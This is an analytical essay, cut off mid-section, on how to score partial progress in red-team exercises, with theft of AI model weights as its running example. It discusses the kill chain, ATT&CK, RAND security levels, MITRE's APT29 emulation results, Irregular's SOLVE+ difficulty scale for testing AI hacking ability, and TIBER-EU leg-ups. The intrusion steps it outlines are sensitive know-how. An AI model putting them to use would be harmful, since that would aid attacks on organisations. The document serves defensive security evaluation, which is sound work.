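# Scoring partial progress along an attack chain in red-team exercises

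## Attack chains, red teams and the protection of model weights

A red-team exercise is a security test in which authorised testers, called the red team, attack an organisation as a real adversary would. They pursue a goal agreed with the organisation's leadership, such as stealing a protected file, and most of the security staff do not know about the test. Many exercises end before the red team reaches its goal. The team enters the network and gains some privileges, but then the defenders catch it or the contract runs out. Scoring partial progress means deciding how much such a result counts against the defender. Banks, government agencies and testers of security products have all had to choose a way to do this. Developers of advanced AI now need one too, since foreign intelligence services have an obvious interest in stealing their models.

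An invented exercise shows the difficulty. An AI developer gives a four-person red team six weeks to steal a dummy copy of a model planted on its research cluster (the linked machines where its researchers train and test models). In the first week, the team emails an engineer a fake conference invitation. When the engineer opens it, the team takes control of the engineer's laptop. The team spends most of the next three weeks searching before it finds saved credentials for the research cluster. In week five, it logs in as the engineer, finds the planted file and reads it. Before the team can send the file to a server outside the company, a security analyst notices that someone has created a huge archive at two in the morning, and locks the account.

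Whether the developer passed depends on what the two sides agreed to count as failure before the test began. Its head of security can accurately say that nothing left the company. The red team can reply, just as accurately, that outsiders read the company's most valuable file and that a slightly less alert analyst would have let them keep it.

### What a thief of weights would have

The planted file stands in for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, layer after layer, to produce its answer. Training adjusts the weights until the answers are good, which for the leading models takes huge computing clusters and a great deal of money. Yet a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills only two terabytes, about the capacity of a portable drive sold in shops. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI,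 Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, points out that thieves could take the weights through a cyberattack or by getting physical access to the machines that hold them.

Anyone who holds a decrypted copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), a thief could operate the model without supervision from the company that made it, and without some of the safety mechanisms the company places around it. The company could no longer block an abusive account or watch for dangerous requests, because the requests would never reach its servers.

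A developer could not take back a stolen copy of its model's weights. A company can reset a stolen password so that it stops working, but stolen weights keep working for anyone who has the software and chips to run them, even if the developer retires the model from its own products. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the developer may not know that a theft has happened. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, but within about a week, in March 2023, somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests, but people had already downloaded and re-shared the files. The leak came from someone who had been given a copy rather than from a break-in, but the aftermath of a break-in would look the same.

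This is why the last step of an attack matters so much to an AI developer. If the analyst in the invented exercise acts a minute before the transfer, the company spends a difficult week changing credentials, rebuilding a laptop and investigating. The same work would not recover the weights if the analyst acted after the transfer was complete.

### Why a vulnerability scan has no "part of the way"

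Red-team exercises differ from vulnerability scans, though people outside the field often confuse the two. A scan is largely automated. Software inspects an organisation's machines, compares what it finds with a database of known flaws, and lists the flaws with a severity rating for each. In a penetration test, testers go further and try to exploit the flaws they find, usually within one system that the client has named. A red team starts with a goal and may pursue it by any route that the rules of the exercise permit, including deceiving employees, while trying to stay hidden.

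A vulnerability scan of the hypothetical developer might have found nothing, since the engineer's laptop and the cluster could both have been fully patched. The weakness was that an engineer with access to the weights kept the login on a machine that also received email from strangers. No entry in a vulnerability database corresponds to that. The red team found it by using each small advantage to gain the next, so its result is a sequence of steps, and an attempt can stop partway through.

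### The kill chain

The best-known description of that order comes from three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin. Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns and Intrusion Kill Chains*, borrowed the term "kill chain" from military targeting and divided an intrusion into seven stages. Here they are, with the matching events from the invented exercise:

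1. Reconnaissance: the attacker picks out targets. The red team finds the engineer's name in a conference programme.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker hides malicious code in a harmless-looking file, here the invitation.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the victim, here by email.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, when the engineer opens the invitation.
5. Installation: the code puts a lasting program on the machine, so that the attacker keeps access after a restart.
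6. Command and control: the program connects to a server that the attacker runs, and the attacker can now give it orders.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came for. Most often this is exfiltration, the moving of data out of the defender's systems, though it can also mean destroying data or moving on to other machines.

Hutchins and colleagues concluded from this that, within a single intrusion, the attacker has to complete all seven stages, while the defender can stop the attack by breaking any one of them. This is closer to the reverse of defenders' common complaint that they must succeed every time while the attacker needs to succeed only once. Their main example was a set of three emailed attacks in March 2009. The third used a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint for which no patch existed, but the defenders recognised it because the attacker had reused parts of the first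 two attacks.

The claim holds for one attempt, but the attacker may try again. Hutchins and colleagues were writing about well-funded groups that return repeatedly, and they wanted defenders to learn from each attempt so that the next would require more resources from the attacker. They also cared about where the chain broke, because a defender who catches an intrusion at the delivery stage has lost nothing, while one who catches it at the seventh stage must work backwards through everything the attacker has already done.

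The kill chain is an awkward scale for scoring the theft of weights, though, because it divides the early part of an intrusion finely and the rest hardly at all. It was developed when malicious email was the main thing to catch. In the invented exercise, the red team completes the first six stages in week one by taking over a single laptop. Everything that should worry the developer (the credentials, the login to the cluster, the reading of the file) falls inside stage seven. A scorer who counted stages would give nearly full marks to a team that controlled one laptop and knew nothing about where the weights were.

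### ATT&CK, and why it is not a ruler

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, publishes a much more detailed description called ATT&CK, a catalogue of what real attackers have done. It has two main layers. A *tactic* is an attacker's aim at a given moment, such as getting in (initial access), obtaining passwords (credential access), moving to other machines (lateral movement) or exfiltration. A *technique* is a way of achieving that aim. Techniques for credential access, for example, include copying passwords from a computer's memory and searching for passwords left in ordinary files. Many techniques are divided into sub-techniques, and the entries include groups that have used them and suggested ways to detect them.

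This gives testers and defenders a shared vocabulary, and a red team can describe its work precisely by listing the techniques it used. MITRE describes the tactics as unordered and notes that a single intrusion need not include them all, so the list is not a reliable measure of progress. MITRE's table has reconnaissance at the left and exfiltration and impact (the destruction or disruption of systems) at the right, but an attacker further to the right is not necessarily closer to succeeding.

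Attackers return to earlier steps. The invented red team surveys its surroundings on the laptop, steals credentials, moves to the cluster, and then has to survey its surroundings again because the cluster is a new place. This puts it back in an earlier column of the table, even though it is now closer to the file. An attacker can also skip most of the columns. A dishonest researcher who already has permission to read the weights needs little more than collection and exfiltration. Some steps also fit several columns at once. MITRE lists the use of a legitimate account under initial access, persistence and privilege escalation, among others, because a working login can serve each of those aims.

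The rightmost column, Impact, distorts scores the most. An attacker who wipes a forgotten test server has reached that column without getting any closer to the weights. Another who has spent a month reading the engineers' internal documentation may have used only two or three techniques, all from the middle columns, yet know exactly where the weights are and who can access them. Counting techniques is also misleading, because a team that tries thirty and gets nowhere scores higher than one that succeeds with five.

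A measure of progress therefore has to come from the organisation under test. It must work out which positions in its network an attacker would have to hold to reach the target file, and what would prove that the red team had held each one. ATT&CK can supply names for the moves between those positions, but not a measure of how far each move takes an attacker towards the file.

### Distance, difficulty and response

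Even when the stages are sensible, a score such as "reached stage three of four" can mean several things, and people who use such scores often switch between those meanings.

The simplest measure of partial progress is how far the attacker got. In the invented exercise, the stages might be compromising the laptop, reaching the cluster, reading the file and exfiltrating it, and the red team completed three of them. Two observers with the same logs should agree on that count. Scoring it as 75 per cent of a theft would be misleading, because giving each stage 25 points wrongly assumes that an engineer's laptop is worth as much to a thief as readable weights.

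Difficulty is separate from distance. Suppose a second developer runs the same exercise, and its red team also reads the file and fails to get it out, but finds the cluster's password in a shared document on the first afternoon. The distance is the same, but the second developer is clearly less secure, because almost anyone could have done what its red team did. To record this, a scorer needs to know how long each step took, how much skill it required, how many failed attempts came before it and whether the testers had outside help, such as a starting position inside the network.

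The difficulty of a stage also changes over time, so one rated hard in an old test may no longer be hard. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) argues that attackers who use AI pose a greater danger across the kill chain as a whole than in the large-scale writing of new exploits, because they can work faster and on more fronts with fewer resources. If so, three weeks spent searching a laptop for credentials is a poor guide to how long the same search will take an attacker next year.

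A distance score also omits whether the defenders noticed the attack, how soon, and what they did about it. In the invented exercise, the developer's staff had most of five weeks to notice the attack, but they missed the malicious email, the takeover of the laptop and a login to the cluster by somebody who was not the engineer. One analyst then stopped the attack. The score doesn't show why a red team stopped, either. The team may halt at the third stage because a control blocked it, because an analyst caught it, because its six weeks ran out, or because it feared damaging a training run worth millions. All four cases produce the same "three of four", but the defender deserves credit only in the first two.

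These measures can conflict. A developer might let its red team past the laptop quickly so that the team can spend the remaining weeks on the cluster, where the developer has more to learn. This would worsen the distance score even though it improved the test. Stage numbers are therefore hard to compare between organisations, or between two years at the same one, unless the testers also report the effort behind each step and when the defenders first reacted.

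### RAND's security levels and the December 2026 ratings

The most widely used scale for the protection of model weights is based on which attackers a developer could probably thwart, rather than on stages. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the US research institute RAND, defines five such security levels. It gives each kind of attacker a rough size, so that "capable" has a more definite meaning.

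| Security level | Attacker the developer can probably thwart | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure |
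| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The scale ranks attackers, whereas a red-team exercise records the stage the testers reached, so a result does not translate directly into a level. One way to relate them is to compare the size of the effort. Four testers working for six weeks put in 24 person-weeks, ten criminals working for four months about 170, and a hundred state employees working for a year about 5,200. If the small team gets readable weights out of the building without special help, the developer very probably falls short of level 3, because a syndicate could do the same with more people and more time. The inference is much weaker if the team fails, because stopping four people in week five is little evidence of what a hundred would achieve in a year.

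On a plain reading of RAND's definitions, a developer can also lose a laptop to an attacker and still meet a high security level. A developer thwarts an attack on its weights if the attacker does not get them, and a developer that designs its network expecting some laptops to be compromised could do that regularly. The levels don't specify how to treat an attacker who reads the weights but fails to get them out of the network.

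In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people who knew the results, reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it. Mehta explains in an account of the newspaper's findings that defences at that level may hold against criminals and other non-state attackers but could fall short against skilled hackers working for a government. Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council at the White House and has examined security at the two companies, told the newspaper that neither fully meets level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from earlier in 2026, had already put the leading AI companies in general at roughly the same level.

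Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the assessments, and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection has some force, because an outside assessor cannot see whether the company's analysts would catch a strange login to the cluster, or how many employees can open the weights. These details could easily separate a developer at level 3 from one just under it. But lack of access can also make a company look more secure than it is, since the assessor also fails to see problems such as passwords in shared documents. The objection also does little to weaken the larger claim that neither company could reliably keep out a capable state. Mehta recounts that Anthropic itself acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

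Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, argued that the companies could do much more and that the government should require them to. Rosen named some of the measures: cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly, and giving fewer employees access to sensitive material. In the invented exercise, the engineer's saved login would have been useless on the laptop if nobody could reach the cluster from a machine that also receives outside email. The red team would also have had far fewer laptops worth attacking if only a handful of people could open the weights. Rosen expects such measures to slow the companies' work on their models, which partly explains why the companies have not fully adopted the measures.

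## One simulated Russian espionage operation, scored in two ways

MITRE wrote a script that lets testers imitate a real espionage group inside a practice network, and recorded what 21 security products detected as the attack unfolded. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, estimated how hard each step of the script would be for a person to carry out. Neither organisation measured how close the attacker came to anything worth stealing.

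The group is APT29, also known as Cozy Bear. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, analysts widely attribute it to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Its best-known operations include the 2015 break-in at the US Democratic National Committee and the 2020 SolarWinds attack, which reached its victims through a software supplier. The script, MITRE's *APT29 / Cozy Bear / The Dukes Emulation Plan* (2020), has two scenarios, each based on a pattern that researchers have seen in the group's behavior. In Scenario 1, the attackers email many people, steal what they can from anyone who is fooled, and switch to quieter tools if the victim looks valuable. The steps draw on public reports about the group's malware across several campaigns, so the scenario is a composite rather than the history of one break-in.

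Its ten steps are these:

1. An employee opens what looks like a Word document. It is really a program, and it gives the attacker remote control of the computer.
2. The attacker searches the computer for documents and media files, packs them into a single file and sends it out.
3. The attacker now wants more from this victim, and sends over a picture with a program hidden inside. The program gets around the Windows control that guards administrator rights and opens a second connection that resembles ordinary web traffic.
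4. The attacker brings in more tools, shuts down the original connection, deletes the files that belonged to it and surveys the computer.
5. The attacker sets up two separate ways back in, so that a restart will not end the intrusion.
6. The attacker copies passwords saved in the browser, along with other credentials.
7. The attacker takes screenshots, records what the user types, gathers more files and sends them to an outside server.
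8. The attacker looks up other computers on the network and uses the stolen credentials to run a program on one of them.
9. On this second computer, the attacker again searches for files, packs them, sends them out and deletes the traces.
10. The first computer restarts, its user logs in, and the two ways back in start working.

Files leave the network at steps 2, 7 and 9, but not at step 10. A defender who removes the attacker at step 3 has already lost documents, so the step numbers don't measure loss. The harm from each theft depends on where the valuable files are. If a company keeps its only valuable file on the second computer, it loses little at step 2. Step 8 is then the dangerous one, because afterwards the attacker only has to find the file, pack it and send it.

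### What the security products noticed

Since 2018, MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations programme has tested endpoint detection and response products, which watch individual computers for signs of an attack. MITRE (2020) released the APT29 results in April of that year and named 21 vendors, who had paid for the tests. With a vendor's product already running on the lab's computers, MITRE's testers carried out the ten steps above and ten more from a slower operation. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, count 134 sub-steps across the two attacks.

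Trend Micro, one of the vendors, explained that MITRE had to disable the products' blocking functions for parts of the test because a product that stopped the attack at step 1 would have left nothing to observe at step 2. MITRE let the attack continue and recorded only whether the products detected it, so the round could not produce a result like "the attacker reached step three of ten".

For each sub-step, MITRE assigned the product one or more of six categories. BlueVoyant's *Interpreting the 2019/2020 APT29 MITRE ATT&CK Vendor Evaluation Results* (2020) explains the categories from the perspective of a company that monitors other firms' networks. The table applies them to one event, the copying of saved browser passwords in step 6.

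| Category | What the defenders would have |
|---|---|
| None | No sign of the copying |
| Telemetry | A record that a program ran and created a file, but no alert |
| MSSP (managed security service provider) | A finding that needed human analysts to interpret the data |
| General | An alert about something suspicious, with little explanation |
| Tactic | An alert that identifies the aim: somebody is after passwords |
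| Technique | An alert that identifies the method: somebody is copying passwords out of the browser |

MITRE also marked detections that came late, and those that appeared only after the vendor had changed the product's settings during the test.

A product could earn several detection categories for one sub-step. Kaspersky's *Round 2 Evaluation results* reports that the company's product earned Telemetry and MSSP for the password theft, because it logged a program with a false name creating a file of passwords and left the analysts to work out what that meant. The product earned Technique, MSSP and Telemetry for the disguised document in step 1. Because of these overlaps, MITRE recorded 3,982 detections in the round, more than the 2,814 possible pairs of 21 products and 134 sub-steps, even though the products missed many sub-steps. In its 2022 round, MITRE began to record only the most informative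 detection for each sub-step.

### Why MITRE gives no grade, and how vendors made their own

MITRE publishes all of this as a large grid and declines to combine it into a total score. MITRE Engenuity, the MITRE offshoot that ran the programme for some years, states in *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* that the evaluations "are not a competitive analysis" and contain no scores, rankings or ratings. Its *Terms of Use* forbid users from claiming that they "won".

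A good argument for this policy is that two companies could read the same grid correctly and choose different products. BlueVoyant employs analysts who write their own alerts from raw records, so it counts every category except None as a success. A small firm with nobody watching the records would get little from Telemetry and should care about alerts.

Within days of the release, however, vendors were claiming success. Trend Micro's score depended on whether detections by its human analysts counted. Without them, its product detected 115 of the 134 sub-steps, or 85.82 per cent, against an average of 66.63 per cent across all the products. With them, the figure rose to about 91 per cent. Trend Micro's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, a marketing page, used the higher figure and called the company the leader in detection on initial product settings. Palo Alto Networks counted attack techniques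 rather than sub-steps. It included those found by a vendor's analysts, but treated a detection that followed a change of settings as a miss. Both companies' rules are defensible, but a company that picks its rule after seeing the results can usually find one that makes its product look good.

The next round, which imitated the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7, produced a starker example. CrowdStrike claimed 100 per cent detection coverage across all 20 steps. Shen and colleagues compared this with MITRE's data, which divides the 20 steps into 174 sub-steps. CrowdStrike's product saw 152 of the sub-steps (87 per cent) and raised an alarm for 64 (37 per cent). Coverage of 100 per cent is possible only if a step counts as covered when the product has seen part of it.

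Counting sub-steps instead of steps makes that trick harder, but it still gives every event the same weight. Shen and colleagues describe an attack from the 2022 round in which a Word document brings a malicious program onto a computer. A product loses one point for each sub-step it misses. In one sub-step, the computer loads the program that carries out the rest of the attack, and a product that misses this cannot easily connect the email to the later theft of credentials. In another, Word loads a different malicious file, and a product that misses this can still make the connection.

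Some sub-steps are barely suspicious. *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, from Forrester, a firm that advises technology buyers, points out that MITRE tests for actions as ordinary as opening a command window. A product that raises an alarm every time this happens will score better in the test, but its owner will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

Shen and colleagues tried their own weighted score. They gave four points for a Technique detection, three for Tactic, two for General and one for Telemetry, then divided the total by the maximum possible for the sub-steps the product detected. A product that only recorded activity would score 25 per cent, and one that identified every technique would score 100. The score therefore distinguishes recording an action from raising a useful alert. But they acknowledge that they chose the multipliers by intuition,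 and a decisive sub-step still counts no more than a trivial one.

### From noticing an attack to stopping it

MITRE has since added tests in which the products may block the attack. In the 2022 round, 21 of 22 products stopped the attack that began with the Word document, though a few did so only after its malicious purpose was clear. They did worse when MITRE split one continuous attack into four short tests. In three of those, 55 to 73 per cent of the products blocked the attacker, compared with 95 per cent in each of the round's first two tests. Shen and colleagues conclude that many products need to detect a run of connected events before they block an attack. The attacker also used stealthier methods in those three tests, so the splitting probably explains only part of the drop. Still, a test that starts in the middle of an attack deprives the products of earlier clues, so it could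 understate how well they work.

In 2024, MITRE began mixing harmless activity into the tests and publishing the number of alerts, because some products had issued thousands in a single scenario. The most recent round, published in December 2025, used attacks modelled on Scattered Spider, a criminal group skilled at deceiving people, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group (MITRE, 2025). For the first time, MITRE attacked cloud systems as well as ordinary computers, and tested whether products could detect the attacker's early reconnaissance. It also gave more weight to blocking attacks.

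Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* explains that the new blocking tests examined how much the attacker had achieved before the product intervened, such as whether they had already stolen credentials. That is much closer to what an AI developer needs to know. One test contained only harmless activity, and products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another test, in which the attacker tampered with the systems that handle logins, because the attack was too hard to tell from legitimate administration. A red team that logs in with an engineer's real credentials poses much the same problem.

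Even after these changes, products with the same detection percentage can differ greatly in how many alerts they give an analyst to review. Techzine reports that CrowdStrike and Sophos both achieved 100 per cent detection coverage in this round, and argues that scores are now too high for the evaluation to count as a difficult test. Forrester found that CrowdStrike's product raised only a handful of alerts in each scenario, while Sophos's raised hundreds.

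Vendor participation has also fallen, from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, and Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, lists Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks among those that withdrew. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, conceded that the team may have made the 2025 test too hard, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that its scores are too high. The programme continues, and the security company Field Effect (2026) announced in May that it would take part in that year's round.

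Several of the vendors that once took part have joined a rival test called PIVOT, which the British firm SE Labs announced in September 2026. Its testers follow each attack from start to finish and record what happened after a detection. They distinguish between products that only identified the attack, products that interrupted it before serious harm was possible, and products that detected something while the attacker went on to gain more privileges or reach more machines. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027. If it reports these outcomes separately, buyers will be able to see whether an alert changed the outcome of an attack.

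### How Irregular rates the difficulty

Irregular used the same Scenario 1 in 2026 to demonstrate SOLVE+, a system for rating how hard a simulated attack is. The company designed it for tests of AI models, and the test's designers assign the ratings before any model attempts the attack. The current version, 0.5, covers six capabilities:

- vulnerability research, which means finding flaws in code;
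- exploit development, which turns a flaw into a working attack;
- intelligence gathering and reconnaissance, outside the target's network or inside it;
- operational security, the work of staying hidden;
- social engineering, the deception of people;
- planning, orchestration and operational diversity, which covers keeping a long operation on course and using many different tools and skills.

The scale runs from 0 to 10 and refers to human skill. A newcomer to security research should manage anything below 4, an experienced researcher anything below 7, and an expert anything below 9. Scores of 9 and above call for the best people in the field. The designers score each capability by rating its narrower parts against reference tables and taking a weighted average. One part of reconnaissance, for example, is how widely the attacker has to search. It scores 0 if the test supplies the exact address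 to attack, 3 if the attacker must look through shared folders and settings files on one computer to find a saved password, and 10 if the target is actively hiding from reconnaissance.

SOLVE+ then combines the first five capabilities into a score for the step. The formula, with c standing for each capability's score and n for the number of capabilities, is:

step score = ln(sum of e^c − (n − 1))

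Here e is the constant 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of raising e to a power. Each extra point stands for about 2.7 times as much difficulty. The formula is easiest to work through by converting each score c to an amount, e^c − 1, adding up the amounts, adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm. Subtracting n − 1 in the formula ensures that a capability the step doesn't require, which scores 0, adds nothing to the total.

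Irregular gives the example of a step that scores 3.0 for exploit development, 1.9 for operational security, and nothing for the other three capabilities. The amounts are 19.1 and 5.7, which sum to 24.8. Adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives 3.2, so the need for stealth raises the step's score by only 0.2. Two capabilities at 3.0 each would have given 3.7. The hardest capability mostly determines the score, which fits the intuition that modest precautions against detection don't make the step much harder for someone who can write a difficult exploit.

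The scenario score uses the same formula, with step scores in place of capability scores and n as the number of steps. Orchestration enters the calculation only at this stage because planning applies to the whole operation. SOLVE+ adds one fifth of the orchestration score, so a perfect 10 adds only two points. Irregular calls the divisor of five its current best estimate.

Irregular gives the APT29 scenario a total score of 5.4, although the hardest step, step 8 (the move to the second computer), scores 3.4. Orchestration scores 4.2 and adds a fifth of that, about 0.8, to the total, so the ten steps must combine to about 4.6, which corresponds to an amount of roughly 95. Step 8 contributes 29 of that. Step 7, the gathering and sending of files from the first computer, scores 3.0 and contributes 19. Step 9, the theft from the second computer, scores 0.8 and contributes just over 1. The other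 seven steps contribute the remaining 45 or so, as they would if each scored about 2. Each step on its own is within a newcomer's range, but the whole operation needs an experienced researcher, which seems right for an attack in which a mistake at any point can alert the defenders.

### Where the judgement comes in

The formula's inputs are human judgements on a scale that Irregular describes as subjective. Irregular tries to keep those judgements consistent by using the reference tables and a second reviewer for every new scenario. The total depends heavily on a few judgements about the hardest steps. If another reviewer rated step 9 a full point higher, the APT29 total would rise by about 0.04, but the same disagreement about step 8 would raise it by about 0.4.

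The total also depends on how the designers divide the attack into steps. If they split a step rated 3.0 into two halves, the total stays the same only if they rate each half at about 2.35. A designer who rates both halves 3.0 because each still seems fairly hard raises the scenario's total difficulty, even though the attack hasn't changed. Irregular recommends building each step around one main capability, which should help, and publishes the score for each step because it regards the total as coarse.

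Two other choices affect what an AI developer can learn from the scale. Irregular leaves out every physical action, such as carrying off a storage drive, reasoning that AI systems cannot currently do these things. It also rates difficulty for humans, because difficulty for models is less settled. An AI attacker may find a long search through files easy and a simple deception hard, or the reverse, so its progress may not match the scores.

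Even perfect difficulty ratings would not measure harm. This doesn't matter for rating tests of AI models, which is what Irregular built SOLVE+ to do, but it would matter a great deal if somebody used the scale to judge a defender. Suppose the second computer held a developer's model weights. Step 9 would then be the theft itself, and it scores 0.8 because an attacker who controls the machine can easily copy files from it. The low score is useful for predicting that an attacker who completes step 8 can very probably complete step 9, but it is almost useless for measuring what the developer lost. Removing step 9 from the scenario would lower the total by about one hundredth of a point.

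## European bank tests with flags and assisted progress

MITRE and Irregular both worked from a script that testers could run on almost any network. European financial authorities test one institution at a time and base the red team's targets on what that institution can't operate without. The European Central Bank (ECB) maintains the method, called TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming), and national authorities run their own versions of it. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes tests that are run on a bank's live systems, normally every three years.

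The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) now makes these tests compulsory for many institutions, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules. The rules apply to systemically important banks, to payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and to several other kinds of institution, unless the authority decides that a particular firm doesn't need a test. The European Commission followed the structure of TIBER-EU, so a bank can use the ECB's document as a handbook for the binding rules.

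A small control team inside the bank manages the test and keeps it secret from the security staff. The bank usually hires an outside red team, and it must hire a threat-intelligence provider to work out who might attack the bank and how. The authority appoints a test manager, who follows the test throughout and approves its main documents.

### From a critical function to a flag

The bank has six months from the authority's notice to decide what to test. It lists its critical functions, meaning activities whose failure would seriously damage its finances, its services or its ability to meet its legal obligations. It identifies the computer systems behind each function. For every system in the test, the control team sets at least one flag, a concrete objective for the red team. The bank's board approves the document and sends it to the authority, which must also approve it.

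The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) gives an example based on payments between banks. Two of the systems behind that function connect the bank to SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment messages. One flag requires the red team to show that it could disrupt the bank's internal SWIFT equipment and delay payments. The other requires it to demonstrate a theft by changing the account that receives the money. The bank labels each flag by what it threatens, which is availability for the first and integrity for the second. A flag for stealing a secret file would be labelled as a threat to confidentiality.

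The control team must also write down what counts as reaching a flag. The red team is working on live systems and may not deliberately interrupt a critical function, so it can capture the first SWIFT flag only by proving that it could cause an outage. The two sides therefore need to agree beforehand on what would count as proof.

Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, runs a national version of these tests called TIBER-NO. Its *TIBER-NO Operational Guide* (2025) advises setting at least one flag for each phase of each attack scenario, so that some flags mark intermediate objectives, such as obtaining a particular set of credentials. If flags marked only final targets, most unfinished attacks would score zero. An AI developer could likewise set at least one flag for each stage of an attack on its model weights.

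Flags can change after the threat-intelligence work, and again during the test if the head of the control team and the test manager agree. This is reasonable because a target may turn out to be irrelevant or too dangerous to attack, but it makes a count of the flags reached unreliable on its own. If a bank drops one unreached flag, its result goes from three of four to three of three, although its security hasn't changed. A score should therefore include both the original and final lists of flags.

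### Twelve weeks in three phases

The threat-intelligence provider proposes attack scenarios, and the control team chooses at least three. The red team then writes a plan that divides each scenario into three phases. It enters the bank's systems in the "in" phase, moves across them towards the target in the "through" phase, and acts on the target and withdraws in the "out" phase. The "out" phase covers more than exfiltration, because redirecting a payment can achieve the red team's goal without moving any data out of the bank.

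The boundary between the last two phases, "through" and "out", is a little uncertain. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) puts the action on the target in "through" and only the withdrawal in "out", but testers commonly treat work on the target system as part of "out". In a theft of model weights, reading the file could therefore fall in either phase. A scorer who reports results by phase should say where "through" ends and "out" begins.

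Active testing lasts at least 12 weeks, a minimum that the European Commission based on experience with earlier TIBER tests. The scenarios may run one after another or at the same time. The security company mnemonic, which carries out these tests, writes in *Leg-ups in TIBER testing* that a single scenario takes four to six weeks, compared with six months to two years for an advanced attacker.

The red team reports its progress to the control team and the test manager at least once a week, and the ECB strongly recommends daily contact too. These updates let the control team compare the red team's position with the milestones in the plan and decide whether the red team needs help.

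The security staff may catch the red team first. They respond as they would to a real attack, and the control team normally lets them. It steps in if the response would harm the business or bring in outsiders such as the police. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) gives the example of staff shutting down critical servers to stop the attack. The control team would then pause the test and deal with the incident, revealing as little as possible so that the test can continue. As a last resort, and with the authority's approval, the red team and the defenders can finish a scenario together. In one version, called catch-and-release, the testers resume the attack after the defenders detect them.

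This makes sense for a bank that wants to learn as much as it can from an expensive test, but it complicates scoring. A real attacker might have lost all access when the servers went down. If the red team captures two more flags after such a pause, those flags show what lay beyond the point of detection, and the bank's staff should still get credit for stopping the attack.

### How leg-ups work

A leg-up is help that the control team gives a red team that can't advance on its own. The European Commission's definition also requires that the red team have no other reasonable way to continue, but a shortage of time or resources is reason enough. The red team's plan lists the leg-ups it expects to need, with a deadline for each. If the red team is still stuck when a deadline passes, the control team provides the help. The control team and the test manager must both approve every leg-up, including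 unplanned ones.

Norges Bank's *TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023) divides leg-ups into three kinds:

| Kind | What the control team does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tells the red team something about the bank's systems | The address of the target system; the name of the security software |
| Assistance | Carries out a task for the red team | Opening the red team's malicious file; plugging in a device |
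| Access | Gives the red team a way into a system | An employee laptop; a working account |

Norges Bank wants control teams to try giving the red team information before giving it access, because information usually helps the least. An access leg-up often lets the red team skip the whole "in" phase, so the rest of the scenario becomes a test from the inside.

The control team may not help the red team by switching off security controls, because the test would no longer reflect the bank's real defences. It also may not hand over a final flag, because nobody would learn anything from that. Norges Bank makes an exception for intermediate flags, so a red team can receive credentials it was supposed to steal and carry on from there. It would be wrong to count those credentials as captured.

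The red team normally has to try a step itself before it gets help. In one Norwegian example, a member of the control team opens the testers' malicious file on a bank computer, on the assumption that some employee would eventually fall for a deceptive email. The control team may do this only after repeated emails have failed because staff ignored them, and not if the bank's software blocked the file. The distinction seems sensible, though it gives the bank little credit for training its staff well.

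mnemonic describes three leg-ups from a recent test. In one scenario, the target was an obscure custom application, and the red team asked for the addresses of the computers that ran it. It had first spent a week looking for them, partly to give the defenders a fair chance to notice the search. The testers later found that they could have pieced together most of the information themselves, so this leg-up really did just save time.

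In another case, the red team controlled a Windows server and was waiting for a particular administrator to log in. The control team found a second administrator with the same permissions and had that person log in instead. The red team then stole the temporary pass that Windows issues to a logged-in user and used it to reach other machines. Giving the red team a password would have been quicker, but the defenders would have lost the chance to detect the theft.

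The most generous leg-up came in a scenario that began outside the bank's network. The red team had spent weeks looking for a flaw in the few web servers it could attack, and receiving some information about their file structure hadn't helped. The control team then installed a web shell for the testers, a small program that lets an attacker run commands on a web server from outside. mnemonic acknowledges that this made the test less realistic but argues that the bank learned more from what followed than it would have from further weeks of searching. That is probably true, but mnemonic sells these tests, and a client may be more impressed by a full attack than by a report that the testers couldn't break into its web servers.

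### Three reasons for help

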